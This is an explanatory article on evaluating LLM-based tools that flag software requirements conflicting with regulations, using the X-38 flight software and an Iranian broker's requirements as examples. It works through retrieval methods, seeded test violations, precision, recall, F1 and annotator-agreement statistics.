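# Using large language models to flag software requirements that conflict with regulations

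## What it means to check software requirements against regulations

Checking software requirements for compliance means comparing what a planned piece of software must do with the laws, standards and higher-level specifications that bind it. Companies in regulated fields such as finance and aerospace have to do this, and still do it largely by hand. In the last few years, researchers have tried to automate part of the work with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a requirement and a rule, and flags the requirement if it breaks the rule.

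*Leveraging Graph-RAG and Prompt Engineering to Enhance LLM-Based Automated Requirement Traceability* (Masoudifard, Mowlavi Sorond and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system and reports tests of it on the requirements for an Iranian online broker's application and for the flight software of NASA's X-38, a crew return vehicle for the International Space Station. Each requirements document has to agree with other documents that rank above it, though the two have little else in common.

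### A requirement and the documents above it

A requirement specification, which engineers often call an SRS (software requirements specification), lists what a piece of software must do. Programmers use it to write code, and testers use it to write tests. In one of the broker's requirements, titled "Bank Account Validation", the customer enters an account number and the name of a bank, and the software looks for a matching record in an internal database and reports whether the account is valid. The last field covers errors. If the connection to the bank has a problem, the system "proceeds without notifying the customer". All the broker's requirements have this form, which follows a 1998 standard from the engineering association IEEE. Of these, 40 are functional requirements, about what the software does, and 66 are non-functional, about qualities such as speed and security.

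The X-38 requirements have no such fields. Each is a numbered statement, usually a single sentence. Requirement 008 concerns System Initialization, the part of the software that runs at start-up. This part must synchronize the vehicle's four processors, which do the same job in parallel, despite "a power on skew of 2.5 seconds", meaning that the processors may get power 2.5 seconds apart.

A software requirement usually sits at the bottom of a chain of documents. Laws and regulations are at the top, written in general legal language. Standards come next, then a specification for the whole system (the aircraft, the trading platform), and then the requirement specification for the software. Each step down involves some translation. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) gives the example of Article 17 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which lets people have their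 personal data erased "without undue delay". An engineer can turn this into one requirement that the system delete a person's data once somebody has approved the request, and another for how soon it must do so. The legal phrase contains no number, so somebody has to choose one. Many clauses never become requirements, because they define a term, set the scope of the law or put a duty on a person rather than on software.

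The chain can also have gaps. Under the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, critical software must have a requirement specification, which engineers usually derive from the system's requirements. But *Software Requirements Engineering*, part of the manual for the reusable real-time operating system RTEMS, notes that RTEMS maintainers generally do not know the requirements of the systems that will use it.

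A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and the rule it must satisfy. The reference text is the passage that states the rule, whether it comes from a law, a standard or a system specification. A person or a model usually judges a pair, which is one requirement together with one reference text.

### Rules about the product, rules about the process

The broker's rules are about the product. They consist of 30 articles for online brokers from Iran's national stock organization, which are mandatory, and an international information security standard, which is encouraged but optional. A reviewer can compare an article with a requirement and judge whether software built to that requirement would comply.

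In aviation, by contrast, the main document for civil aircraft software, DO-178C, contains very little about what a flight computer should do. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes it as a process-oriented framework, with objectives to meet, activities to carry out and records to keep. How much of this a project must do depends on how serious a software failure could be. Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft and kill people, has 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, has 26. Level E software has no effect on safety and is exempt.

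So nobody can use DO-178C to show that the number of seconds in requirement 008 is wrong. DO-178C does require a review of the requirements themselves. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) carried out this review for a drone and list its seven objectives in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*. The objectives apply to the "high-level requirements", which are roughly the contents of a requirement specification. The last column follows Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate '78* (2018), a NASA analysis of the reasoning behind DO-178C.

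| Objective | The high-level requirements must | Applies at Level D |
|---|---|---|
| A-3.1 | comply with the system requirements | yes |
| A-3.2 | be accurate and consistent | yes |
| A-3.3 | be compatible with the target computer | no |
| A-3.4 | be verifiable | no |
| A-3.5 | conform to standards | no |
| A-3.6 | be traceable to the system requirements | yes |
| A-3.7 | have accurate algorithms | no |

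Holloway and Graydon explain that A-3.1 matters because software can satisfy every high-level requirement and still fail to do its job if those requirements misstate the system requirements. They also note that DO-178C doesn't define "accurate" or explain why the three Level D objectives should be enough. The scheme relies on the system requirements being right, since an error in them won't show up when the high-level requirements are checked against them.

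The X-38 test belongs to this second category. Its specification dates from April 2000, more than a decade before DO-178C, and its reference texts come from the requirements for the vehicle's fault-tolerant computer. Comparing the specification with those texts is the kind of work that A-3.1 and A-3.6 now prescribe for aircraft.

A fault in a broker's application can cost people money but will not normally injure them, so the application is not safety-critical in the strict sense. A missed violation therefore has different consequences in the two fields, but the checking task is the same, so one system could attempt to check both documents.

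### What counts as a violation

A violation is a pair in which the requirement contradicts the reference text or fails to meet it. Suppose an article required brokers to notify customers whose bank accounts they could not verify. The broker's account requirement would clearly contradict that article, because it has the system continue without notifying the customer.

Omissions are harder to see because there is no wrong sentence to find. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical taxi app that is about to enter the European market. One of its requirements is to collect users' personal information. The GDPR provisions on collecting data directly from people and on consent both apply to this requirement, but it has no consent step.

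Whether that is really a violation may depend on the other requirements, since one of them could deal with consent separately. For this reason some systems start from the rule. *ArgRE* (2026) and *QUARE* (2026) both describe groups of language models that negotiate a set of requirements, with a compliance check at the end. In ArgRE a clause counts as covered if at least one accepted requirement satisfies it. QUARE's check retrieves the requirements closest to each clause, and a separate model then labels the clause satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The score is

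coverage = (clauses satisfied or partially satisfied) / (all applicable clauses).

Counting partial satisfaction as coverage seems generous, because a consent clause that the specification only partly meets would raise the score as much as one it fully meets.

A requirement can also set a weaker limit than the rule allows, and to spot this the reader has to know whether a larger or smaller number is weaker. The reference text for requirement 008 gives a "maximum 2.5-second power-on skew", so software that coped with only 1.5 seconds would fall short. Masoudifard and colleagues also print a version of the requirement with 3.5 seconds. If that version means "any skew up to 3.5 seconds", the software would do more than the rule requires, and flagging the mismatch would arguably be a false alarm. If it means exactly 3.5 seconds, the requirement doesn't cover shorter skews. For response times,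 the larger number is the weaker one. *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance* (Robert, Olea and Hindka, 2025) gives the example of a specification that requires processing within 5 milliseconds and a design document that specifies 50.

Some rules do not apply to a given requirement. Another requirement of the fictional taxi app involves no personal data, so it has no trace link to the GDPR and cannot violate it. A checker that does not determine whether a rule applies will mistake any difference between the requirement and the rule for a violation.

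The same studies often cover two other problems, neither of which is a violation in this sense. The first is conflict between requirements, which can arise even when no regulation applies. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the requirements into logic and uses a solver to test whether they can all hold at once. The second is poor wording. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested language models on criteria from INCOSE, the international council of systems engineers. A requirement that is unambiguous (open to only one interpretation) and singular (covering one thing) meets two of these criteria but can still be illegal.

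The distinction is not perfectly clear. INCOSE's criterion "correct" is about whether a requirement accurately represents the need or higher-level requirement behind it, which comes close to A-3.1. Inconsistent terminology also blurs the distinction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, found that authors use "non-compliance", "inconsistency", "discrepancy" and "violation" interchangeably. The survey uses "non-compliance" only for conflicts with regulation and "inconsistency" for the rest.

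### How people do it by hand, and when

Robert and colleagues write that in US defence procurement, teams of analysts compare project documents with checklists drawn from official directives and standards. They read at length or search for keywords. Keyword search fails when two documents use different words for the same thing, and reviewers who read at length can miss conflicts when they get tired. Even the broker's 106 requirements and 30 articles make 3,180 possible pairs to check. Reviewers avoid most of these by first judging which articles are relevant, but if they wrongly exclude an article, they miss any violation of it.

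The drone project of Zrelli and colleagues had only 16 high-level requirements, few enough for the team to check thoroughly. They linked each requirement to the system requirement it came from in a table called a traceability matrix. A reviewer who had not written the requirements then checked them against a list of the DO-178C objectives, and the author corrected any defects found. Before this review, the team had also run a logical model of the requirements, which exposed two gaps. One requirement was vague about when the drone should start an avoidance manoeuvre, and another gave no order of priority for simultaneous threats. At that stage, fixing them only required rewriting some sentences.

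The usual argument for checking requirements before anyone writes code is that errors cost more to fix later. In the NASA study *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein and colleagues (2004) set the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. Fixing the same error cost 3 to 8 units in design, 21 to 78 in integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These figures are for systems like a large, complex spacecraft, and I don't expect them to hold for a broker's website.

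Other estimates vary even more. *Programming During RE* (Berry, 2022) collects figures for the cost of fixing errors found in testing, which range from 6.7 to 1,000 times the original cost. A post on the blog of the programmers' association ACCU, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, dismisses claims of order-of-magnitude increases as folklore and adds that finding mistakes early also costs money. The exact multiplier is doubtful, but it is easier to believe that later fixes cost more, since a wrong sentence is cheap to change before anyone has built anything on it. The point about the cost of finding mistakes is fair, and a cheap automatic reader could reduce that cost.

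### One check with a language model

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. After "the cat sits on the", for example, it gives "mat" a high probability. Recent large models can also follow written instructions, called prompts, so the same model can summarize a contract or compare two passages without new training.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and a program can measure this by the cosine of the angle between them:

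similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is close to 1 for passages that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. This can help where keyword matching fails. For example, another requirement of the taxi app, "I want to stop receiving notifications", falls under the right to withdraw consent but doesn't contain the word "consent".

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines document search with a language model. A program first searches a collection of documents, often using embeddings, and then gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question. The model can then work from the actual text of an article instead of relying on what it learned in training. Graph-RAG, the variant that Masoudifard and colleagues used, searches a graph of entities and relationships extracted from the documents.

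To check requirement 008, the system uses the requirement as a query. It cleans the text, divides it into smaller parts, and searches the graph for related passages, such as the one about the 2.5-second skew. It then puts the requirement and the passage in a prompt that asks whether the requirement conforms to the passage or violates it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 long since overtaken by newer models, returns a verdict and a short explanation. The requirement is flagged if the verdict is "violates".

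A person then decides what to do about it, and the explanation gives that reviewer something to test. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, judging a company's conduct against a data protection rule. The model's explanation was that the company had complied because it had publicly disclosed its outsourcing and the list of its data processors. This left out the rule's conditions about time. Someone who knows the rule can notice that omission in the explanation, but could not have noticed it from the verdict "complies" alone.

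Robert and colleagues want people to make the final decisions, partly because some omissions turn out to have a good reason. In aviation, a team must have a tool qualified before relying on its output without full manual verification. Human review protects better against false alarms than against missed violations, which is why researchers score the two separately, as precision and recall. A false alarm takes up some of the reviewer's time, but a reviewer who reads only the flags will never see a violation the tool missed.

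## How test sets are built and how precision, recall and F1 are calculated

Researchers measure how well a system flags violations by running it on a set of pairs whose correct labels they already know, then comparing its labels with the correct ones, called the ground truth. The scores depend on the system and on where the pairs came from and who labelled them.

### The two test sets

Masoudifard and colleagues have three classes, which are compliant pairs, violations, and "irrelevant" for requirements that have no matching passage in the reference documents.

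The broker set has 223 requirement-article pairs: 121 compliant, 68 violations and 34 irrelevant. Two software engineers from the broker project refined the specification by hand and matched its requirements with related articles of the Iranian online-trading rules. The set contains only about 7% of all possible pairs.

The X-38 set has 420 pairs: 346 compliant, 54 violations and 20 irrelevant. Its reference texts come from a higher-level specification of the same project, so a good score on it does not directly measure how well a model reads regulations. The two documents share a technical vocabulary, and engineers wrote one to follow the other, while a broker's requirement and an article of trading law have much less in common.

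The researchers selected 105 of the X-38 requirements. Twenty had too little matching material and became the irrelevant class. The other 85 appear in the 346 compliant pairs, about four reference texts per requirement. The "compliant" label relies on trace links, which the original engineers recorded in a document to show which requirement belongs to which passage. But a trace link only shows that someone connected two passages. If the engineers made a mistake in 2000, the test set lists a real violation as compliant, and a system that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

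### Seeded violations

The researchers seeded all 54 X-38 violations by removing important words from compliant requirements or replacing those words with wrong ones. The version of requirement 008 with a skew of 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5 looks like one of these alterations.

Some of the 68 broker violations were probably seeded too, though the paper leaves this unclear. Masoudifard and colleagues describe the alterations only when they introduce the X-38 set. But later they list "manual modification of requirements to create non-compliance" as a threat to the validity of the whole study, and they mention misplaced and masked words without limiting this to one set. Also, if the irrelevant class is left out, 36% of the broker pairs are violations, which would be a remarkably high share for a real broker.

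Seeding errors is useful because real violations are rare and companies do not like to publish them. A researcher can make as many seeded errors as the test needs and knows the right answer for each. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) defends artificial spelling mistakes partly because the supply is unlimited. It also lists the usual objections. Artificial errors can be unrealistically easy to find, they can occur in the wrong proportions, and some are impossible to find because the altered text is as acceptable as the original. Requirement 008 may have the last problem, since the altered version may not break the rule.

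In the X-38 set, seeding could make the task easier in at least two ways. The reference text still contains the word the researchers replaced, so a fairly literal comparison can expose the change. Deleting a word can also leave a sentence that looks damaged, which a model could notice without reading the reference text. A simple control would test how many altered requirements the model picks out when it sees only those requirements, but Masoudifard and colleagues do not report one. They attribute the better results on the X-38 set to its concise requirements and similar style, but the seeding could also explain some of the difference.

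Evidence from other fields suggests that this worry is reasonable. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark of machine translation errors, compares detection methods on natural translations and on translations from a model that researchers deliberately disturbed. It concludes that findings from the disturbed translations are unlikely to transfer to natural ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for false citations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 on citations that researchers made by altering correct ones and 0.66 on citations that a language model invented. The paper calls these results comparable, although a gap of 19 points seems too large for that description. It also warns that nobody has shown synthetic and real errors to be equivalent.

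Asking people whether the errors look real doesn't solve the problem, because a model's errors can look real and still differ from the ones people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators attributed 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a model to students, and rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' own. Yet the model mostly made clean, single mistakes, and 68% of them were faulty conditions or boundary values. The students' mistakes were messier, and 28% fitted none of the main categories. A requirement with one wrong number in it is more like the model's mistakes than the students'.

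The alternative to seeding problems is to have experts identify those already in the requirements. Shefa and colleagues did this for requirement quality, using sets of requirements that people had written for notional engineered systems. The best Anthropic model they tested found a median of 47% of the problems that the experts had identified. This is far below the recall on the X-38 set, but the difference can't be attributed entirely to seeding, because judging whether a requirement is necessary or well written is a different task.

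### Working the scores by hand

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each correct label, how often the system assigned each possible label. Masoudifard and colleagues publish one for each of their two test sets, using their best configuration, Graph-RAG with GPT-4o. The results are from 2024, but precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way for any model.

| Correct label | System: compliant | System: violation | System: irrelevant | Total |
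|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-38: compliant | 334 | 11 | 1 | 346 |
| X-38: violation | 1 | 51 | 2 | 54 |
| X-38: irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Broker: compliant | 110 | 8 | 3 | 121 |
| Broker: violation | 6 | 60 | 2 | 68 |
| Broker: irrelevant | 10 | 3 | 21 | 34 |

Precision and recall need only two labels, "violation" and "not a violation", so compliant and irrelevant pairs go together. Each pair then falls into one of four groups: violations found, violations missed, false alarms, and pairs that the system correctly left alone. The formulas are

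precision = found / (found + false alarms)

recall = found / (found + missed)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, the ordinary average is 55% but F1 is 18%.

In the X-38 set the system found 51 violations and missed 3, one of which it labelled compliant and two irrelevant. It also flagged 11 compliant pairs. So

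precision = 51 / 62 = 82.3%

recall = 51 / 54 = 94.4%

F1 = 87.9%.

In the broker set it found 60 violations and missed 8. It raised 11 false alarms here too, 8 on compliant pairs and 3 on irrelevant ones:

precision = 60 / 71 = 84.5%

recall = 60 / 68 = 88.2%

F1 = 86.3%.

Merging the "compliant" and "irrelevant" labels into one hides some mistakes. The system labelled 10 of the broker's 34 irrelevant requirements as compliant, and after the merger these count as correct. That is fine if the only purpose is to find violations, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the "compliant" labels as evidence that each requirement satisfies some article. Including irrelevant pairs also affects the precision. If the researchers had left them out, the broker precision would have been 60 / 68, or 88.2%.

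The third label, "irrelevant", may also help explain why the system missed violations. The prompt lets the model answer only "Conforms" or "Violates", so "irrelevant" presumably means that the search found no reference text close enough to the requirement. If so, the model never received the right passage for two of the three missed X-38 violations, and a more accurate model would not have caught them.

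The headline figures are correct when recalculated from these two matrices, but the scores for some other configurations are harder to reconcile with the test set. The paper reports a recall of 80.56% for one broker configuration. With 68 violations in the test set, recall changes in steps of about 1.5 points, and no whole number of detected violations gives 80.56%. Finding 58 out of 72 would give that figure, but the paper doesn't explain why the total would change.

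### How much a recall of 94% can vary

The X-38 set has only 54 violations, so missing one more would have lowered the system's recall by almost two percentage points. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values for the true recall that fit the result reasonably well.

The textbook interval adds and subtracts a margin around the observed share. For 51 out of 54 it runs from 88% to slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving the centre towards 50% when there are few cases. With p for the observed share, n for the number of violations and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

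(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

This gives a range of about 85% to 98% for the X-38 recall and about 78% to 94% for the broker recall. The ranges overlap substantially, so the results don't show that the system was better at finding violations in one set than in the other. At a broker recall of 78%, the system would miss more than one violation in five.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formula treats every pair as independent, but results for pairs that share a requirement or an article are likely to be correlated. The ranges also account only for chance in which violations ended up in the set, not for the possibility that real violations are harder to find than seeded ones.

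### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the system gets right. On the X-38 set it is (51 + 355) / 420, or 96.7%. When violations are rare, a system can have high accuracy without finding any of them. A program that never flags anything would be right on 87.1% of the X-38 pairs, because 366 of the 420 are not violations. If only one pair in a hundred were a violation, it would be right 99% of the time.

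Precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem by leaving out the pairs that the system correctly ignored. Other measures put them back in a more careful way. Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues, in *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, use two of them to score models that look for ambiguous requirements. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of non-violations that the system leaves alone. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four groups at once:

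MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP stands for violations found, FN for violations missed, FP for false alarms, and TN for pairs correctly not flagged. MCC is 1 for a perfect system and around 0 for one that guesses.

F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. Both belong to a family of scores:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

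With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2, a missed violation lowers the score as much as four false alarms do.

The next table gives these measures for the two matrices and, for comparison, for two useless programs, one that never flags a pair and one that flags every pair. The MCC of these two programs is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so the table shows it as 0, the usual convention.

| | Accuracy | F1 | F2 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
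|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-38, GPT-4o system | 96.7% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 0.86 |
| X-38, flags nothing | 87.1% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| X-38, flags everything | 12.9% | 22.8% | 42.5% | 50% | 0 |
| Broker, GPT-4o system | 91.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 0.80 |
| Broker, flags nothing | 69.5% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Broker, flags everything | 30.5% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 50% | 0 |

Balanced accuracy and MCC rate both useless programs no better than chance, but F2 gives almost 69% to a program that flags every pair in the broker set, because violations are so common there. An F2 score therefore means little without the share of violations in the test set. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it can stay high when violations are rare and most flags are false.

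### Should recall count for more than precision?

Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has argued for years that recall should count for more than precision in "hairy" tasks. In *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks*, he defines these as tasks that people can do without much difficulty on a small scale but can't manage on a large one. Compliance checking fits this description well. Someone who knows the rules can usually judge one pair of requirement and rule, but finding every violation among thousands of pairs is much harder. People therefore need much more help with finding every violation than with judging individual pairs. Berry wants recall as close to 100% as possible, even if many flags are wrong, because otherwise somebody has to go through the whole document again to find what the tool missed. *The case for dumb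 requirements engineering tools* (2012) suggests that for some tasks a tool with less than 100% recall is no help, and that the user may be better off working by hand.

Few tools would ever meet that standard. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026) sets a more practical one, the recall that an expert achieves by hand, and uses 85% as an illustration. The broker recall of 88.2% would just pass, but nobody measured how many of the 68 violations an engineer would have found unaided, so we can't tell whether the system beat a person.

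Berry's main argument is about how much the reviewer has to read. From the definitions of precision and recall he derives

share of pairs flagged = prevalence × recall / precision,

where prevalence is the share of all pairs that are violations. Suppose that prevalence is 10%. One tool has 100% recall and 50% precision, and another has 90% recall and 70% precision. F1 favours the second, by 79% to 67%. But the first flags only 20% of the pairs and the second 12.9%. Reading another 7% of the pairs seems a small price for finding the last tenth of the violations, especially if the alternative is to read all of them.

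Berry also proposes a way of choosing β. If one pair in ten is a violation, a reviewer working by hand has to examine about ten pairs to find one, so β should be about 10. In general, β is 1 divided by the prevalence of violations, or more if checking a flag takes less time than examining a pair from scratch. However, he suspects that squaring such a large β in the formula gives recall too much weight.

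The weighting can change which system scores higher. On the broker set, the published percentages for Graph-RAG with the smaller GPT-4o-mini fit 64 violations found, 4 missed and 31 false alarms. GPT-4o leads on F1, by 86.3% to 78.5%, but the two are almost level on F2, at 87.5% and 87.2%. With Berry's β, which is about 3.3 for this set, GPT-4o-mini leads by 91% to 88%. It finds four more violations than GPT-4o and raises 20 more false alarms, a trade that most people worried about a regulator would accept.

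Berry quotes Hey, Keim and Corallo, who chose F1 for a tool that selects requirements for a later step. They feared that if they valued recall more highly, the tool would let through so many requirements that it no longer filtered anything. Berry replies that researchers can measure how much a tool lets through, and should do so before they worry about it. This is a good reply for a test set, but it assumes that reviewers judge the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. Berry concedes in a footnote that reviewers almost always reject a few real findings along with the false ones.

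He also limits his argument to tasks that are unavoidable, need near-complete recall, and would otherwise require a full search by hand. These conditions may well hold for flight software. But a broker with a small legal team would probably never check every possible pair, so a tool that finds most violations with few false alarms could improve on its current practice.

Ben Slimene and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center weigh missed problems against false alarms according to the stage of the project. They tested models on 225 synthetic spacecraft requirements. When identifying ambiguous requirements, DeepSeek v3.1 missed 15 and raised 31 false alarms, while Llama 3.3 missed 60 and raised 5. The team prefers a model that misses fewer problems, as DeepSeek did, while engineers are still drafting. Once the documents are stable, they would accept a more conservative model to reduce the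 number of flags. This seems more useful than trying to agree on a single correct weighting of precision and recall. It also requires researchers to publish the counts, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

### Counting pairs or counting requirements

The counts so far are of pairs, but an engineer may care more about requirements, because those are what somebody has to rewrite. The two ways of counting can give very different results. In the X-38 set, 11 of the 346 compliant pairs were false alarms, or about 3%. If each concerned a different requirement, they would affect 11 of the 85 requirements, or 13%. A requirement with more reference texts has more chances of a false alarm.

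Recall can be higher when counted by requirement than by requirement-article pair. Suppose a requirement violates two articles and the system detects only one violation. Recall is 50% by pair but 100% by requirement, because the system flagged the requirement. An engineer who fixes only the reported violation will leave the other in place.

Etezadi and colleagues report results both by requirement-provision pair and by requirement for a related task, in which GPT-4o links requirements to the GDPR provisions that apply to them but doesn't judge whether the requirements comply. One of their documents describes the password manager KeePass and has 73 test requirements with 57 correct links. The model found 45 of these links and added 107 wrong ones, so its precision by pairs was 29.6%. Its "success rate" by requirements was 83.6%, because it gave exactly the right links for 5 requirements and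 all the right links plus some wrong ones for another 56, which also counts as success.

Success rates like this should be compared with a baseline. An off-the-shelf embedding model found none of the 57 links in the same document and still had a success rate of 45%. Many of the requirements had no links, so a model that predicted nothing was right about them.

### When the labellers disagree

Every score is calculated on the assumption that the ground truth is correct, but sometimes it isn't. For example, one KeePass requirement is that a database that needs a key file must not open without it. The human labellers linked this to the GDPR provision on security. GPT-4o also suggested confidentiality, which counted as a false positive although it seems sensible. Etezadi and colleagues acknowledge that several suggestions counted as errors in this way may be relevant in context.

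To see how far the labels depend on the labeller, researchers have two people label the same pairs independently. The share on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), a benchmark about conflicts between the regulations of different countries, two people labelled 101 pairs of passages as agreeing, diverging or silent. They gave the same label to about 90% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.85. They hardly ever disagreed about silence (κ = 0.98) but were less consistent about whether two rules agreed or diverged (κ of about 0.8). With requirements,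 too, it is probably easier to say whether a rule applies than whether a requirement meets it. The wording of the source papers resolved six of the ten disagreements. The other four were borderline and kept the label from the first round.

The same 90% agreement would give a lower kappa in a set where violations are rare. If two people each picked 54 of the 420 X-38 pairs at random and labelled them as violations, they would agree on about 78% of the pairs by chance, so 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.55. In a more extreme case, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that experts checking annotations agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly everything they checked was correct. The paper therefore also reports PABAK, a version of kappa calculated as 2 × observed agreement − 1, which comes to about 0.85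 here.

A high PABAK doesn't prove that the labellers agree about the rare class, which is the one that matters for violations. Ben Slimene and colleagues deal with this by also calculating positive agreement:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of items that both people label positive and b and c are the numbers that only one of them does. Their rules for building a ground truth are strict. If kappa is at least 0.75 and positive agreement at least 0.80, they settle only the disagreements. If kappa is between 0.60 and 0.75, they also recheck about a tenth of the agreements. Below 0.60 they stop, discuss 10 to 20 hard cases and label again. One of their two labellers was OpenAI's GPT-5, however, so a model helped to write the answers against which they scored other models.

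Letting people see a model's output before they finish labelling could change its scores a great deal, judging by an experiment with an older model, Llama 2. In *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024), software engineers judged the quality of ten requirements for a stopwatch app, first on their own and then after seeing the model's verdicts and explanations. Agreement between the engineers and the model rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.75, and the model's precision rose from 50% to 88%, although the model had not changed. The explanations may have pointed out flaws that the engineers had overlooked, or the engineers may have just given in. We can't tell which from the scores, which is a good reason to finish labelling before anyone sees the system's output.

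Masoudifard and colleagues report no kappa for either set. The wording of the seeded violations leaves less room for disagreement, but it would be useful to know how often the two engineers disagreed about the same article in the broker pairs.

### Why one run is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but in practice its answers can still differ slightly between runs. A seed is a number that starts the random process, so changing it gives another sample of the model's answers.

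Etezadi and colleagues ran their prompt with five seeds at each of two temperatures. The average F2 over their four documents was between 59.3% and 61.1% at temperature 0, and between 56.9% and 59.5% at 0.5. Scores for single documents varied more. At 0.5, the KeePass score ranged from 51.5% to 60.7%, a difference that many papers would present as an improvement. For their main comparison they used a seed they describe as arbitrary, which happened to have the highest average of all ten runs. This makes little difference to their conclusions, since the other prompts did far worse, but a mean over the runs would have been safer.

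Masoudifard and colleagues report one figure for each configuration, so readers can't tell how much the 87.9% and 86.3% would vary between runs. Shefa and colleagues report medians from 100 independent runs.

*QUARE* builds repetition into the system by prompting its model three times on whether a set of requirements satisfies a clause and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional mistakes but not with those the model makes every time. There seem to be many such consistent mistakes, because Shefa and colleagues found that changing the temperature had only a modest effect on the errors.

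## How the system finds the rules that apply to a requirement

Running a prompt several times cannot help if the model never receives the right rule. In the system of Masoudifard and colleagues, the model can check only the rules that a search finds. The broker has only 30 mandatory articles, but a company that answers to several regulators may have thousands of clauses.

Masoudifard and colleagues built two searches. One is plain RAG, which they use as a baseline, and the other is Graph-RAG.

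### Plain RAG, step by step

A plain RAG system splits the reference documents into passages in advance and calculates an embedding for each one. When a requirement comes in, the system embeds it too, compares it with every passage by cosine similarity, and puts the best matches in the prompt.

The system commonly keeps either a fixed number of passages, such as the five most similar to the requirement, or every passage whose similarity passes a threshold. With a fixed number, the model always receives passages, even when no rule applies, while a threshold may leave it with none.

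Passage size also matters, because a short passage may separate a rule from its conditions and a long one may bury the rule in other material. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, tested several sizes on a related task, checking one company's documents against questions drawn from regulations. GPT-4 caught at most 5% of the non-compliant cases with passages of 200 characters, and 30% with five passages of 3,000 characters. But when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, such as one showing that a supplier can comply through its cloud provider, all four models in that test did best with passages of 800 characters and worst with passages of 3,000. So the best size seems to depend on the prompt, and a team would have to test the two together. Splitting the documents at logical boundaries instead of at a fixed length took 1,674 seconds, against 65 for the 800-character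 passages, and was not competitive.

The search also depends on the embedding model. Masoudifard and colleagues used a small, freely available one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for their baseline. Etezadi and colleagues compared 38 such models on a set of healthcare requirements with links to HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They scored each model by roughly the chance that a correct link gets a higher similarity than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 came eleventh with 0.76, and the best model scored 0.86. The model that led the general ranking for language tasks came sixteenth. A better choice of model might therefore have strengthened the plain RAG baseline and reduced the lead in F1 that Masoudifard and colleagues report for Graph-RAG.

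### Building the graph

Plain RAG compares the requirement with each passage separately, so it can miss parts of a rule that are in different places. For example, in the broker's rules, Article 25 adds obligations to the subject of Article 1. If a requirement closely resembles Article 1 but hardly resembles Article 25, plain RAG would return only Article 1. Graph-RAG records the connection between the two articles, so a search that finds one can continue to the other.

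Masoudifard and colleagues first clean the text by removing formatting, special characters and stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of" that give little information about a text's subject. This is risky in compliance checking, because widely used stop-word lists include "not" and some include "without". If "without" were removed from the broker's account requirement, the system would "proceed notifying customer" when the bank connection failed, the opposite of what was intended. Removing special characters could also delete the decimal point in "2.5 seconds". Masoudifard and colleagues do not list their stop words, but the reference texts they print are intact sentences, so the cleaning may affect only the search and not the text the model finally receives.

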